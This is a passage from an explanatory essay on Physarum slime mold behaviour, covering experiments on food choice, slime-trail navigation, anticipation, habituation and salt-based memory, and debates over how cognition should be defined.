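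It is surprising that the signal starts at the poorer food rather than the richer one, because earlier studies had found that the region near an attractive substance influences the rest of the cell. Ray and colleagues suggest that food still triggers the changes in contraction, perhaps through chemicals they did not measure, and that the end at the poorer food influences how contractions coordinate along the tube.

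Ray and colleagues also warn that transfer entropy does not measure causation. If a wave of contraction travels from left to right, contractions at the left end will help predict those at the right, whatever started the wave. A richer food might soften its end of the tube and draw fluid from the other end. Contractions at the poorer end could then come first without carrying any information about the food there. Ray and colleagues still tentatively think that neighbouring parts of the tube influence one another, because forces and chemicals pass between them. They propose testing this by disturbing the contractions at one point and observing the effect elsewhere.

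The fourfold difference also needs some caution, because the team analysed the two conditions with different settings. For each condition, they chose the smoothing and history length that gave the most total transfer, with a history of three steps for identical foods and ten for unequal ones. They subtracted the transfer between unrelated tubes, which removes some of the error this could introduce, but using the same settings would make the conditions easier to compare. They also suggest raising the quality of the poorer food in steps. If the transfer weakened steadily as the foods became more alike, it would be clearer that the signal between the ends depends on the difference in food quality.

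### Comparing as an outcome and as an operation

In a weak sense, a plasmodium compares two foods whenever its treatment of one depends on the other. The plasmodium meets this standard if hunger does not explain the decoy effect. A thermostat that sends heat to the colder of two rooms also meets it. For comparison to be an inner operation as well as an outcome, a state inside the cell must track how much better one food is than another and steer the body.

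Comparing and choosing are difficult to separate in a network of tubes, because the net flow of fluid from a poor food to a rich one depends on the difference between the foods. But that flow is how the body moves, so it is the choice taking place. An inner comparison would require a state that depends on this difference and affects the body's advancing fronts in some way beyond the fluid that each front takes from the others.

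Research on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, suggests how researchers might find such an operation. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans* traces the worm's violations of transitivity, regularity and independence from irrelevant alternatives to single sensory neurons, in which one option changes the response to another. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* attributes inconsistent choices to normalization, in which the nervous system scales its response to one input by its response to all of them. In both accounts, the options interact early, as the worm senses them, and researchers can look for this interaction by recording the response to an odour with and without a second odour present.

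The equivalent test for the slime mold would be to measure how fast the wall contracts and how much it softens at the 3 per cent oatmeal, with and without the 1 per cent oatmeal elsewhere on the plate. A difference would not prove that the slime mold compares its options, because the 1 per cent oatmeal also draws fluid away, and losing fluid could itself change the contractions.

A decoy without food could solve this problem. Disturbing the contractile layer at one spot can start directed movement in a plasmodium, so experimenters might be able to make a spot in the dark draw in as much fluid as 1 per cent oatmeal does. If the preference for the 3 per cent food still rose to 80 per cent, competition for fluid would be enough to explain the decoy effect, and no part of the cell would have to register that the decoy was the poorer food. If only real oatmeal had the effect, and experimenters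 had ruled out hunger, information about the decoy would have to reach the other fronts by another route, such as a chemical in the fluid. Experimenters could then look for a chemical whose level followed the difference between the foods, and change that level without changing the foods. If the plasmodium then behaved as though the difference had grown, that would be strong evidence that it compares its options in the second sense.

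## Memory and learning

In the two-armed bandit experiment, a plasmodium could have favoured the richer arm without remembering anything, because it may still have been sitting on most of the food it had found. Evidence of memory has to come from cases where present conditions can't explain the behaviour. Suppose two plasmodia meet identical strips of agar containing quinine, a bitter chemical, and one hesitates for hours while the other crosses almost at once. The difference must come from a lasting effect of what the plasmodia experienced earlier.

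Reid defines memory as any means of storing and retrieving information, and points out that a computer has it too. A slime mold almost certainly has memory by that definition, so it matters more where the information is stored, how long it lasts and whether a simpler explanation fits the data. Learning is harder to establish. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, define it as a change in behaviour caused by experience, but breaking a leg is also an experience that changes an animal's behaviour. Experimenters therefore have to rule out injury, tiredness and dulled senses before they call a change learning.

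### A trail outside the body

Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012), in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, first checked that plasmodia avoid slime trails. They placed plasmodia at the base of an agar Y, with the same oat food at the end of each 4-centimetre arm. When one arm carried slime, 39 of 40 plasmodia took the clean one. When both arms carried it, the plasmodia showed no preference. The researchers took this as a sign that avoidance is a choice, since the cell stops avoiding slime when no clean ground is available. But simple repulsion could produce the same result, because equal repulsion from both arms would cancel out, just as uniform light had no effect on the path of a tube between two foods.

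The main test used a problem from robotics. A robot that always heads straight for its goal gets stuck in a U-shaped obstacle, because every way out leads away from the goal at first. The researchers laid a U of plastic film on agar, with a 5.2-centimetre base and 3.5-centimetre arms, and put glucose behind it. The sugar spread through the agar under the film and drew the plasmodium into the U, while the dry film kept it from crawling across. On clean agar, 23 of 24 plasmodia reached the glucose within five days. Only 8 of 24 did so on agar that another plasmodium had coated with slime, which kept a cell's own trail from standing out. Plasmodia on the coated agar also spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered.

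The cells' average speed was about the same on both surfaces, and when the team left out the U, all but one plasmodium in each group reached the glucose, in similar times. This suggests that the coating neither slowed the cells nor masked the sugar. It mattered because it removed the contrast between ground the cell had already covered and new ground. On clean agar, the cell gradually fills the inside of the U with slime, until its front does better by advancing elsewhere. The cell has to detect slime on contact, but it needs no internal record of where it has been.

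Avoiding its own slime does not always help a plasmodium. In 2017 Smith-Ferguson and colleagues put small plasmodia in three kinds of maze, again with and without a coating of slime. According to Reid, the trail helped in open mazes with scattered obstacles and in simple corridors with two decision points and three paths, but not in a complex maze with three decision points and several long dead ends. A plasmodium that took a wrong turn there had to go back over its own slime, and its aversion to the slime hindered it.

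Plasmodia also respond to slime left by other plasmodia. The slime in the Y-maze came from a different plasmodium of the same laboratory stock, so the cells were avoiding ground they had never visited. Reid's review describes plasmodia that avoid the trails of starved or stressed plasmodia but approach those of well-fed ones. A plasmodium normally avoids the slime of another species, *Didymium bahiense*, but will cross it if the only alternative is slime from its own species. A strong enough food signal overrides the avoidance.

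Sims and Kiverstein argued in 2022 that the slime mold's trail is part of its cognition even though the trail lies outside the cell. They build on the extended mind, an idea the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when other people would recall them. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory if it plays the role that memory plays for everyone else. Sims and Kiverstein similarly reason that some of the slime mold's navigation takes place outside its body, because the cell lays down the trail and changes course when it encounters it again.

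One objection is that using a mark is not the same as remembering. A walker who sees footprints in the snow and turns another way need not remember having been there, and would turn even if the footprints were someone else's. Researchers who study the slime mold's trail make a similar distinction. In *Amoeboid organism uses extracellular secretions to make smart foraging decisions*, Reid, Beekman and colleagues list memorising and marking as separate ways of avoiding visited patches. *The brainless slime mould that remembers where it's been*, an article in The Conversation by members of the 2012 team, calls the slime mold's method "patch-marking" and compares it to the chemical marks that honeybees leave on flowers they have emptied.

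Another difference between the slime and Otto's notebook favours the objection. The notebook lets Otto act on information about a museum while he is still at home. The slime affects the plasmodium only where the two touch, so the cell never uses the trail's information about a place while it is elsewhere. Sims and Kiverstein can reply that memory need not work at a distance. The U-shaped trap cannot settle this, because both sides expect the cell to behave the same way.

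### Wide tubes and thin ones

Kramar and Alim located a memory inside the body, in the pattern of tube widths that food leaves behind. Reid suggests that the widening of tubes near food amounts to memorising where it is, and their shrinking elsewhere to forgetting other places. Wide tubes carry far more fluid than thin ones, so if the cell meets more food in the same direction, the softening substance will spread mainly along the tubes that the earlier food widened.

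The 2007 flow equations give a rough idea of how long such a record could last. If the tubes adapt in 20 minutes, the upper end of Meyer and colleagues' range, a tube that lost all its flow would keep 5 per cent of its conductivity after an hour. It would keep 47 per cent of its radius after an hour and 22 per cent after two. The past could permanently determine the outcome only if the exponent μ is above 1, because the starting widths can then determine which arm of an unequal ring survives.

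Tube widths are memory in Reid's sense, but so is a dry riverbed, which records where water once ran and guides the next flood. An old pattern of tubes would be more impressive if it changed a later choice. Experimenters could test this by taking the first food away and then offering equal foods on both sides. They would first have to trim the plasmodium to a symmetrical shape, because its body would already have moved towards the old food and might reach that side sooner for that reason alone.

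### Slowing down on schedule

In 2008 Saigusa and colleagues reported that plasmodia can slow down when a cold spell is due. Cold, dry air makes a plasmodium crawl more slowly. The team applied it in short bouts at regular intervals, such as once an hour. After three bouts they skipped the fourth, and plasmodia slowed at that time anyway. When no more cold came, the plasmodia went back to crawling normally. Reid reports that six hours later, a single cold spell brought back the anticipatory slowing.

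The usual explanation involves oscillators. Cheng (2022), in *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators*, defines an oscillator as a unit that produces periodic action from within, and finds them in the movement of organisms from bacteria to sea turtles. Suppose the plasmodium contains many chemical oscillators with different periods, and cold pushes them all in the same direction. An oscillator with a 60-minute period is at the same point in its cycle at every hourly cold spell, so the pushes add up. One with a 40-minute period goes through one and a half cycles between cold spells, so the second push undoes the first. After three cold spells, the oscillators with periods near an hour are swinging strongly together, and they slow the cell an hour later whether or not the cold arrives.

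The same account explains why the slowing fades. Oscillators with periods of 55 and 65 minutes start together but are moving in opposite directions after about three hours, so their effects cancel. The return of the slowing after six hours is harder to explain. A single cold spell pushes every oscillator alike, so the hourly ones must have kept some change from the training, perhaps a larger swing that was hidden while they were out of step. The cold spell could then bring them back into step.

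If the oscillator account is right, anticipation in the slime mold may be much like the motion of a child's swing, which keeps time after the pushing stops without expecting the next push. The effect after six hours, however, goes beyond leftover motion. The account also needs slow rhythms, and the tubes' pumping alone does not provide an hourly one, since they contract about 36 times an hour. Reid thinks the cell may time intervals with its own oscillations, as rats seem to, but calls the idea untested. Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, have since reported anticipation in a much smaller amoeba.

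### Getting used to quinine

The best-known evidence of learning in the slime mold is habituation. Boisseau and colleagues started with 416 plasmodia and dropped six that failed to cross a practice bridge. For the next five days, each plasmodium had to cross a fresh 13-millimetre agar bridge to reach its food. The bridge was plain for 200 plasmodia, contained quinine for 140 and caffeine for 70. Both chemicals repel plasmodia, but the doses were low enough for them to cross unharmed.

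On the first day, plasmodia took about an hour to move onto a plain agar bridge and another hour to cross it. Those facing quinine waited two and a half hours and then took four hours to cross, sending out only a thin strand. Those facing caffeine waited almost five hours but crossed as fast as the plasmodia on plain agar. By the end of the five days, the quinine group was crossing twice as fast as at the start, and both groups were spreading more broadly across the bridge. On the sixth day, both groups' strands were as wide as those on plain agar, though the quinine group was still somewhat slow to cross and the caffeine group was still slow to start.

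Plasmodia from the plain-bridge group showed the full aversion when they first met quinine or caffeine on day six, so practice at crossing bridges does not explain the change. Plasmodia used to quinine avoided caffeine as strongly as untrained ones did, and those used to caffeine likewise avoided quinine, so tiredness does not explain it either. After two days of plain bridges, the aversion to quinine returned completely and the aversion to caffeine returned partly.

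The experiment does less to rule out dulled senses. Boisseau and colleagues suspect that the change happens in the cell's primary sensors, because getting used to either quinine or caffeine did not carry over to the other. A cell that had lost some of its quinine receptors would also ignore quinine and still avoid caffeine. The loss would have to last from one day's crossing to the next, which is long for ordinary sensory fatigue but possible. In dishabituation, a strong, unrelated stimulus brings a faded response back at once. This would be a useful further test, because such a stimulus should not restore missing receptors.

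A substance that builds up and drains away would produce the same curve. If each daily crossing left one unit in the cell and half the total disappeared each day, the cell would contain 0.5 units before the second crossing, 0.75 before the third and 0.97 before the sixth. The level would rise quickly and then flatten out, much as the aversion fell in the experiment. With no exposure after the sixth day, only about 0.25 units would remain on the ninth, so most of the aversion should be back. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, which gives equations for the quinine experiment, notes that researchers have not adequately explored the mechanism, though there is a candidate for salt.

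### A memory made of salt

In 2016 Vogel and Dussutour fused plasmodia that had got used to salt with others that had not. The fused cells crossed a salty bridge readily, and the leading part was as likely to come from the untrained side as from the trained one. Quanta Magazine (2018) presented this as communication, with untrained slime molds acquiring a learned behaviour from trained ones. Reid objects that two plasmodia become one when they fuse and their contents mix, so there is no longer an untrained individual to acquire the behaviour.

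That objection has less force against another part of the study, in which the researchers separated the partners again. Untrained plasmodia separated after one hour of contact with trained ones still avoided salt. Those separated after three hours, by which time a tube had formed between the two bodies, ignored it, so something had evidently passed through the tube.

The memory may have been the salt itself. In *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds* (2019), Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues trained plasmodia on salt for six days and found that sodium accumulated inside them. They then let the plasmodia dry into dormant crusts and revived them a month later. The revived plasmodia still contained the sodium and still tolerated salt. The team also made untrained plasmodia absorb sodium for two hours, and these behaved as though they had been trained. A 2021 study by Boussard and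 others, which Reid cites, supports the idea that absorbed salt travels round the cell in its fluid as a "circulating memory".

If the cell absorbs quinine and caffeine as it does salt, absorption would explain nearly everything in the bridge experiment. The aversion would fade as the chemical built up and return as the cell got rid of it, and there would be no reason to expect a cell full of quinine to tolerate caffeine. Absorption explains one result from the fusion study less well. A single trained plasmodium changed the behaviour of a body made of three or four, although its salt would have been three or four times more dilute. Perhaps a small amount of salt is enough. Measuring the sodium in fused cells of different sizes would show whether tolerance varies with concentration.

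Whether this is learning is partly a matter of definition. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning as a change in internal state in response to a stimulus, followed by an appropriate change in behaviour towards the same stimulus. Absorbing salt fits this definition, but so does filling the stomach, which makes an animal less interested in food and which hardly anyone would call learning. The two-hour experiment strengthens this comparison, because the plasmodia became tolerant without repeated encounters on a bridge. Boussard and colleagues describe this as implanting a memory, but it could equally mean that no memory is involved beyond the chemical state of the cell.

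Smith-Ferguson and colleagues then found that experience with salt can have the opposite effect. In *Experience shapes future foraging decisions in a brainless organism* (2021), they offered plasmodia better food that came with a risk (salt, light or lavender). They tested the same individuals repeatedly and kept only those that continued to make the same decision, forming one line that took the risk and another that avoided it. Plasmodia exposed to salt became more averse to it in both lines, and those exposed to light became more willing to enter it, even though selection should have pushed the two lines apart. Exposure to lavender made no difference.

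A response that grows with repetition is called sensitisation, and it is also a simple form of learning. But salt can harm a cell, so the growing aversion could be a sign of damage. Reid reports the team's suggestion that their plasmodia accumulated more salt than the earlier ones, whose exposure was long but not repeated. That may be right, but if absorbed salt explains both less avoidance and more of it, the explanation is incomplete without the dose at which the effect reverses. The light result is more interesting here because a plasmodium cannot store light as it can salt, so whatever made the cells bolder was a change in the cells themselves.

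Taps, like light, leave nothing behind to absorb. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism, contracts when something jolts it and gradually stops contracting if the jolts continue. UC San Francisco's *No brain required* (2026) reports that this habituation uses molecular machinery like that of neurons. But *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs blocking the production of new proteins made the cells learn faster, the opposite of their effect in animals. Testing the slime mold with repeated taps or light would show whether it, too, can get used to a stimulus without storing it in its fluid.

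### Linking two events

Habituation changes an organism's response to one stimulus, while associative learning connects two stimuli, as when Pavlov's dogs began to salivate at a signal that came before food. Many researchers treat associative learning as stronger evidence of cognition. As of 2023, Reid knew of only one published claim that *Physarum* can learn this way.

In that study, from 2011, Shirakawa and colleagues paired food with a low temperature, which plasmodia normally avoid. Trained plasmodia later moved towards the cold as well as towards food, while untrained ones avoided it. This could mean that the trained plasmodia had learned to associate cold with food, but they had also spent time in the cold and may simply have got used to it, as Dussutour has pointed out. Temperature also alters a plasmodium's metabolism, its speed and how quickly it takes up chemicals, any of which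 could change where it goes. Other reviewers found the data insufficient to judge whether the conditioning had worked, and according to Reid, Shirakawa and colleagues conceded that simpler explanations were possible.

A third group of plasmodia, given the same amounts of food and cold but at separate times, would have helped. If these plasmodia also lost their aversion, exposure to the cold would be the cause, and only an additional effect in the paired group would point to an association.

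Claims about learning in other single cells have met similar doubts. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* re-examines experiments from the 1950s in which Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into dishes of *Paramecium*, a swimming single-celled organism. The cells later gathered around a clean wire. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water could have attracted them. If so, the record of past events was outside the cells, as the slime mold's is in its trail. The review argues that researchers can now reinterpret these criticisms and should reconsider the general view that single cells cannot learn associations.

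More recent claims concern amoebae. Money (2026), in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, compares amoebae that find food by its position in an electric field to shoppers following the smell of bread. In the best-known experiment (De la Fuente et al., 2019), amoebae that usually crawl towards the negative electrode met an attractive chemical at the positive one. Afterwards, many crawled to the positive side even without the chemical. Amoebae may tend to keep crawling in the direction they were already going, so the important comparison is with amoebae that the chemical drew the same way while the current was off.

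In 2026 a group at Harvard that included Samuel Gershman tested the pond organism *Stentor*. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes how the researchers gave each dish a weak tap, which usually causes little contraction, followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over roughly the first ten pairs the cells came to contract at the weak tap, and then the response gradually declined. The decline could be habituation overtaking the association. The rise could be an association or sensitisation, in which the strong taps make the cells more responsive to any disturbance. Giving other cells the same number of weak and strong taps, but with the strong ones at unpredictable times, distinguishes association from sensitisation.

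Failure to find associative learning is also hard to interpret. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues suspect that researchers have tried and failed to demonstrate it in many organisms without publishing the results. They argue that *Physarum* may never have faced strong selection for any learning more complex than habituation, but concede that nobody has tested it thoroughly. Animals with nervous systems can fail to show associative learning too. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (Kelso, Snyder and Gershman, 2026) reports no evidence that flatworms learned to connect light with a shock, with either old or modern training methods.

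## What counts as cognition

Most biologists will call a flatworm cognitive even if it cannot learn to connect light with a shock, because it has a brain. They are less ready to call the slime mold cognitive, since it has no brain. Researchers can agree that the slime mold picks the richer food, gets used to quinine and slows down when a cold spell is due, and still disagree about whether any of this is cognition, because they define cognition differently.

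Researchers differ partly because they start from different places. In *The biogenic approach to cognition* (2006), Pamela Lyon calls the traditional approach "anthropogenic" because it takes human thinking as the model and works down towards simpler creatures. Her "biogenic" approach starts with biology, especially what organisms must do to survive, and works up. Researchers who take the anthropogenic approach often don't count the slime mold as cognitive, while those who take the biogenic approach usually do.

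### Sensing, valuing and acting to stay alive

Lyon's 2015 paper *The cognitive cell* begins with a definition from animal psychology, Sara Shettleworth's description of cognition as "the mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store, and act on information". Lyon's own definition extends this to microbes and emphasises how the information helps an organism stay alive.

In *Reframing cognition* (2021), Lyon, Keijzer, Arendt and Levin built a research programme on this idea and named it basal cognition. They want cognitive scientists to work as other life scientists do, and to study how simple organisms find what they need and avoid harm to understand how later ones, including humans, do the same. *Counting with Cilia* quotes the programme's description of cognition as a set of capacities for "becoming familiar with, valuing and exploring, exploiting or evading environmental features"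 in pursuit of an organism's existential goals. On a modest reading, valuing something only requires treating it as good or bad, as a plasmodium does when it creeps towards glucose and away from blue light.

The slime mold easily meets this definition. In *Slime mould* (2017), Vallverdú and colleagues aimed to replace the view that it has "just automated biochemical mechanisms" with the view that it is a "creature of thoughts". According to Reid, they found *Physarum* studies that illustrate each of Lyon's ten principles of minimal cognition, the simplest kind that counts as cognition. But bacteria meet the definition too, so meeting it is little reason to think an organism has thoughts.

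The main objection is that the definition makes all life cognitive. Some researchers accept that consequence. *Grounding cognition* argues that cognition is a basic activity of all living things, because every organism has to maintain itself and doing so requires control processes that make decisions. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, published in 2026, also attributes cognition to every life form from bacteria to humans.

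If every organism is cognitive, calling the slime mold cognitive tells us little more than that it is alive, which we knew without maze experiments. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, add that if cognition began with life, the main puzzle about its evolution becomes the origin of life, and everything afterwards is an elaboration. They also point out that the claim that all organisms share the same cognitive capacities by descent assumes their last common ancestor had those capacities, which similar behaviour in living species is not enough to prove. Sims is not opposed to basal cognition research, and has argued that the slime trail is part of the plasmodium's cognition. He and Fábregas-Tejeda want researchers to treat the reach of cognition as an open question, to be settled one capacity and one group of organisms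 at a time.

### Sensing and moving

In 2006 van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken proposed defining minimal cognition as sensorimotor coordination, in which an organism links what it senses to how it moves. Under this definition bacteria are capable of cognition, but some of their activities don't count as cognitive. In a later definition that Reid quotes, van Duijn adds that this coordination serves to secure the best surroundings for the organism's metabolism and internal stability.

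A bacterium short of glucose can adjust its chemistry to the conditions by making enzymes that digest another sugar, or it can change the conditions by swimming somewhere with more glucose. On this definition only the swimming is cognitive, because making the enzymes is part of metabolism itself.

A plasmodium that crawls towards food therefore qualifies as cognitive, since taxis is enough. The definition depends on separating movement from feeding, though, which is harder in a plasmodium than in a bacterium because the two are partly one process. The flow that carries nutrients round the body also carries the body to the food. When the cell withdrew from the maze and gathered on the oat flakes, it was both moving to a better place and arranging itself to digest a meal.

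Reid describes an older criterion for cognition that requires feedback inside the organism. The part of the organism that acts must also influence the part that senses, whereas a non-cognitive organism only reacts to a stimulus. Reid thinks the plasmodium meets this criterion without neurons, because each contracting region pulls on its neighbours and changes how they respond.

Cheng uses two examples to show what feedback adds. When a person's head turns, the inner ear detects the movement and the eyes swing the other way. The eye movement has no effect on the inner ear, so this is a simple reflex. When a striped drum turns around an insect, the insect turns with it, which reduces the apparent motion that made it turn. Cheng calls this kind of loop a servomechanism. Feedback makes a real difference to how behaviour works, but a household thermostat uses it too, so feedback alone is a low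 standard for cognition.

Many researchers think that simple taxis should not count as cognition. *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) collects answers from eleven researchers. One of them, Barbara Webb, who studies insects and robots, would reserve the word "cognition" for cases such as an animal acting towards a goal it cannot currently perceive. That excludes a plasmodium following sugar and a cricket walking towards a mate's song.

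The definition may also be too narrow, because someone who plans a chess move with closed eyes is thinking without coordinating any movement. Van Duijn and colleagues can reply that they were describing where cognition begins, and that silent planning grew out of coordinating movement. That history gets some support from the hypothesis that nervous systems first evolved to coordinate muscles in bodies too big for tiny beating hairs to move. Reid suggests that the plasmodium solved the same problem differently, since its pumping lets information cross a body that is enormous for a single cell.

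### The toolkit

Reid divides cognition into sensing, communication, navigation, decision-making, memory and learning, and checks whether *Physarum* has each ability. Reid concludes that it "clearly possesses many of the hallmarks of cognition". This approach is practical because experimenters can test each ability separately and compare the slime mold with animals that have taken the same test.

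The case for decision-making is strong because Reid defines a decision so broadly. The case for learning is weaker, because the cell may get used to a chemical simply by absorbing it. The case for communication depends on using the word loosely. Biologists usually require a signal, which is an act or structure that evolved because of its effect on others, and a receiver whose response evolved too. Reid finds no evidence of signals between slime molds, only of cues, which are traces that happen to be informative. For example, a plasmodium responds to a cue when it avoids ground where a starved one has been.

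A list also leaves it unclear how many of the tools an organism needs, or why they belong together. A computer has memory, as Reid says, and a thermostat senses temperature. *On Having No Head* (Baluška and Levin, 2016) partly answers this by defining cognition as everything that underlies the acquisition, storage, processing and use of information, at any level of biological organisation. It also reproduces a scale of cognitive levels, from simple reflexes to systems that model themselves and their surroundings. On this view, a system is cognitive to the extent that describing it at one of these levels helps researchers predict or control it.

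That standard gives different results for different slime mold experiments. Equations for flow and pressure predict that the short tube will survive in a maze, so describing the cell as solving a problem adds little. In the two-armed bandit experiment, a rule about how much food the plasmodium had found so far predicted its movements better than taxis towards the next piece did, so a description in terms of information was useful.

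Critics doubt that the words on the list keep their usual meaning. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims report Loy and colleagues' view that nobody has shown beyond dispute that "learning" and "memory" in organisms without neurons resemble what cognitive scientists study under those names. The bee researcher Lars Chittka complains in Bayne and colleagues' collection that broad definitions let researchers make fashionable claims about intelligence when they have found only information processing. He thinks cognition involves "offline processing", meaning activity that does more than reflect current sensory input. But he also admits there is no clear line between cognition and simpler processes such as habituation, and that the same circuits can do both.

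### Representations with meaning of their own

Adams and Aizawa proposed a much stricter definition in 2001, in response to the claim that Otto's notebook was part of his memory. Their "mark of the cognitive", meant to separate cognitive processes from those that merely aid cognition, was representation with non-derived content. The words in Otto's notebook refer to a museum only because people have agreed what they mean, so their content is derived. If Otto remembered the address himself, his memory would be about the museum regardless of what people had agreed. On this view the notebook aids Otto's cognition without being part of it, and the same would apply to the slime trail.

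Adams applied the argument to simple organisms in 2018. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's *Are plants cognitive?* reports his view that plants and bacteria respond to current conditions in a hardwired, inflexible way. Lee's *What is cognitive about plant cognition* describes the related charge that anyone who calls plants, slime molds or bacteria cognitive is misusing the word or changing the subject.

The charge of inflexibility does not fit the slime mold well. Its response to quinine changes over several days, and it slows down when a cold spell is due, even if none comes. Adams could reply that a cell loaded with quinine is still reacting to present conditions, since the quinine is inside it, and that oscillators can keep time without representing anything. These replies depend on how the cell works, so experiments can test them.

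Adams requires more than flexibility, however. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims explain that Adams expects representations to have intensionality, meaning that it matters how they present their object. For example, a person can believe that the evening star is bright without believing that Venus is bright, although the evening star is Venus. It is hard to think of anything a plasmodium does that would need a state like this.

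The same is true of many animals, which is the strongest objection to the definition. In *What is cognition?*, the philosopher Tim Bayne gives a demanding version of such a view. He ties cognition to concepts, which a creature must be able to recombine and to use when their objects are absent. For example, someone who can think that a lion wants to eat her must also be able to think that she wants to eat the lion. An ant might meet part of this standard, because it keeps a running record of the distance and direction back to its nest and, as Cheng describes, uses it to get home. But that does not show that the ant can recombine parts of the record into new thoughts, and a roundworm seems even less likely to meet the standard.

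Adams could accept these exclusions, since a definition is not wrong just because it leaves out worms. But scientists who study worms and ants call their subject cognition and do useful work without checking for intensionality. Allen (2017), in *On (not) defining cognition*, argues that the distinction between derived and non-derived content has no basis in the science and seems to come from introspection. Allen also thinks that "representation" is no better defined than "cognition". Cheng's career illustrates the problem. In the 1980s Cheng used representations in rats' heads to explain how they find their way, but later emphasised feedback loops and oscillators, which also operate in bacteria.

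Webb suggests a standard between these extremes, that cognition is "the ability to use a model". Without a model, an animal can still learn which action brings a reward in each situation and repeat it. A model also lets it work out where a series of actions would lead, so it can adjust at once when its goal changes. By this standard, animals that plan would count as cognitive even if they had no sentence-like representations. Nobody has shown that the slime mold plans like this.

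### Doing without a definition

Allen thinks it is a mistake to search for a definition of cognition. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, and fish experts are not troubled that "fish" names no single branch of the evolutionary tree. People could also study samples of gold long before anyone could say exactly what gold was. For Allen, "cognition" is an umbrella term. The experiments and models nearly always concern something more specific, such as memory or decision-making, and settling what counts as cognition would not change them. *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive* similarly argues that cognitive science does not need anyone to prescribe its subject matter in advance.

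In *What is cognition?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes agrees that the word "cognition" only needs to indicate an area of research. "Liberals" call a process cognitive if it handles information adaptively and scientists can usefully model it as computation. "Conservatives" require something like human reasoning. Both uses are legitimate, but Heyes warns against treating evidence of cognition in the liberal sense as evidence of it in the conservative sense. Heyes's example is the rooks that dropped stones into water to bring a floating worm within reach. They were certainly handling information, but Heyes thinks they were no more likely to be reasoning than rats that press a lever for food. Much of the publicity about the slime mold encourages the same confusion.

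Smith-Ferguson and Beekman, who both experiment on slime molds, went further in 2020. Reid quotes their proposal to stop using the term "in favour of discussing various forms of information processing". Bence Ölveczky, a neuroscientist who contributed to Bayne and colleagues' collection, would abandon the term even for animals, because he thinks researchers should instead describe the particular algorithms that brain circuits carry out.

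Reid suspects that some cognitive scientists commit the "no true Scotsman" fallacy by changing their definitions of cognition whenever an organism without a brain passes a test. Dropping the word "cognition" would prevent this, but "information processing" has its own problems. Allen notes that the mathematical theory of information leaves out meaning, and that its creator, Claude Shannon, urged caution about applying it in fields it was not made for. The phrase also covers thermostats. It works best when a researcher specifies which information the cell stores, where it is and what it changes.

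### Literal and figurative words

Even without the word "cognition", researchers would have to settle whether a slime mold literally remembers or decides. Their use of quotation marks shows some uncertainty about such words. In 1972 Macnab and Koshland suddenly raised the concentration of an attractive chemical all around some tumbling bacteria. The bacteria began to swim steadily, but in different directions, depending on which way each had been moving, so they must have been comparing the present with the recent past. Allen observes that Macnab and Koshland put quotation marks around the bacteria's "memory" but not around "experienced". By 2008 other researchers were writing about memory in bacteria without the marks. The slime mold literature has changed in the same way. The 2012 study of the slime trail had "memory" in quotation marks in its title, but Reid, its first author, left them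 off when reviewing it in 2023.

Carrie Figdor defends the literal reading in *Pieces of Mind* (2018), arguing that scientists have good reason to apply psychological words to other organisms when mathematical models of human behaviour also fit them. The drift-diffusion model, for example, describes decisions by both fruit flies and people. If the same model fits both, "decide" can mean the same thing in both cases, and human decisions are not the standard for what the word means.

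Evidence from the slime mold gives this argument mixed support. The basic drift-diffusion model does not explain why plasmodia reach one of two equal foods sooner when both are rich. But the rule that best fitted the bandit experiment resembles the matching law, in which an animal divides its responses among options in proportion to the rewards it has received from each. Reid reports this pattern in pigeons, rats, coyotes and humans.

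A shared equation can also be weak evidence of shared cognition. In the flow model, a ring-shaped plasmodium responds to the ratio of two lengths, much as people respond to ratios of weights, but current also divides between two wires according to the ratio of their lengths, and nobody thinks the wires perceive length. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims describe a related, more recent argument by Figdor that when one type of model fits both cognitive animals and organisms without neurons, the model leaves out how their behaviours are related, either evolutionarily or conceptually.

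A word can apply literally to two things that work by different mechanisms. A heart and a water pump both literally pump, though they work differently and have very different histories. Similarly, a slime mold could literally decide between two foods, in the thin sense of selecting one by its features, without doing anything like what a person does when deciding between two jobs.

### Which disagreements are about facts

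| What cognition requires | Proposed by | Is the slime mold cognitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing, valuing and acting to stay alive | Lyon and colleagues | Yes, like bacteria |
| Coordinating sensing with movement | Van Duijn and colleagues | Yes, because taxis is enough |
| A toolkit including memory, learning and decision-making | Reid | Yes, though the evidence for learning is disputed |
| Using a model | Webb | Not on present evidence |
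| Representations with non-derived content | Adams and Aizawa | No, on Adams's view |

One way to sort these disagreements is by which experimental results would change each verdict. If researchers proved that a plasmodium gets used to quinine only because quinine builds up inside it, Reid would have to weaken the claim about learning. Lyon and Adams would not have to change their verdicts; for Lyon, the cell would still be sensing, valuing and acting. If someone demonstrated associative learning, Reid would welcome the result but expects that many cognitive scientists might dismiss it as "just another neat trick". Experiments can test what the cell stores, how long it keeps it and whether it can plan, but further experiments on taxis will not settle whether taxis counts as cognition, because that is a question of how the word is used.

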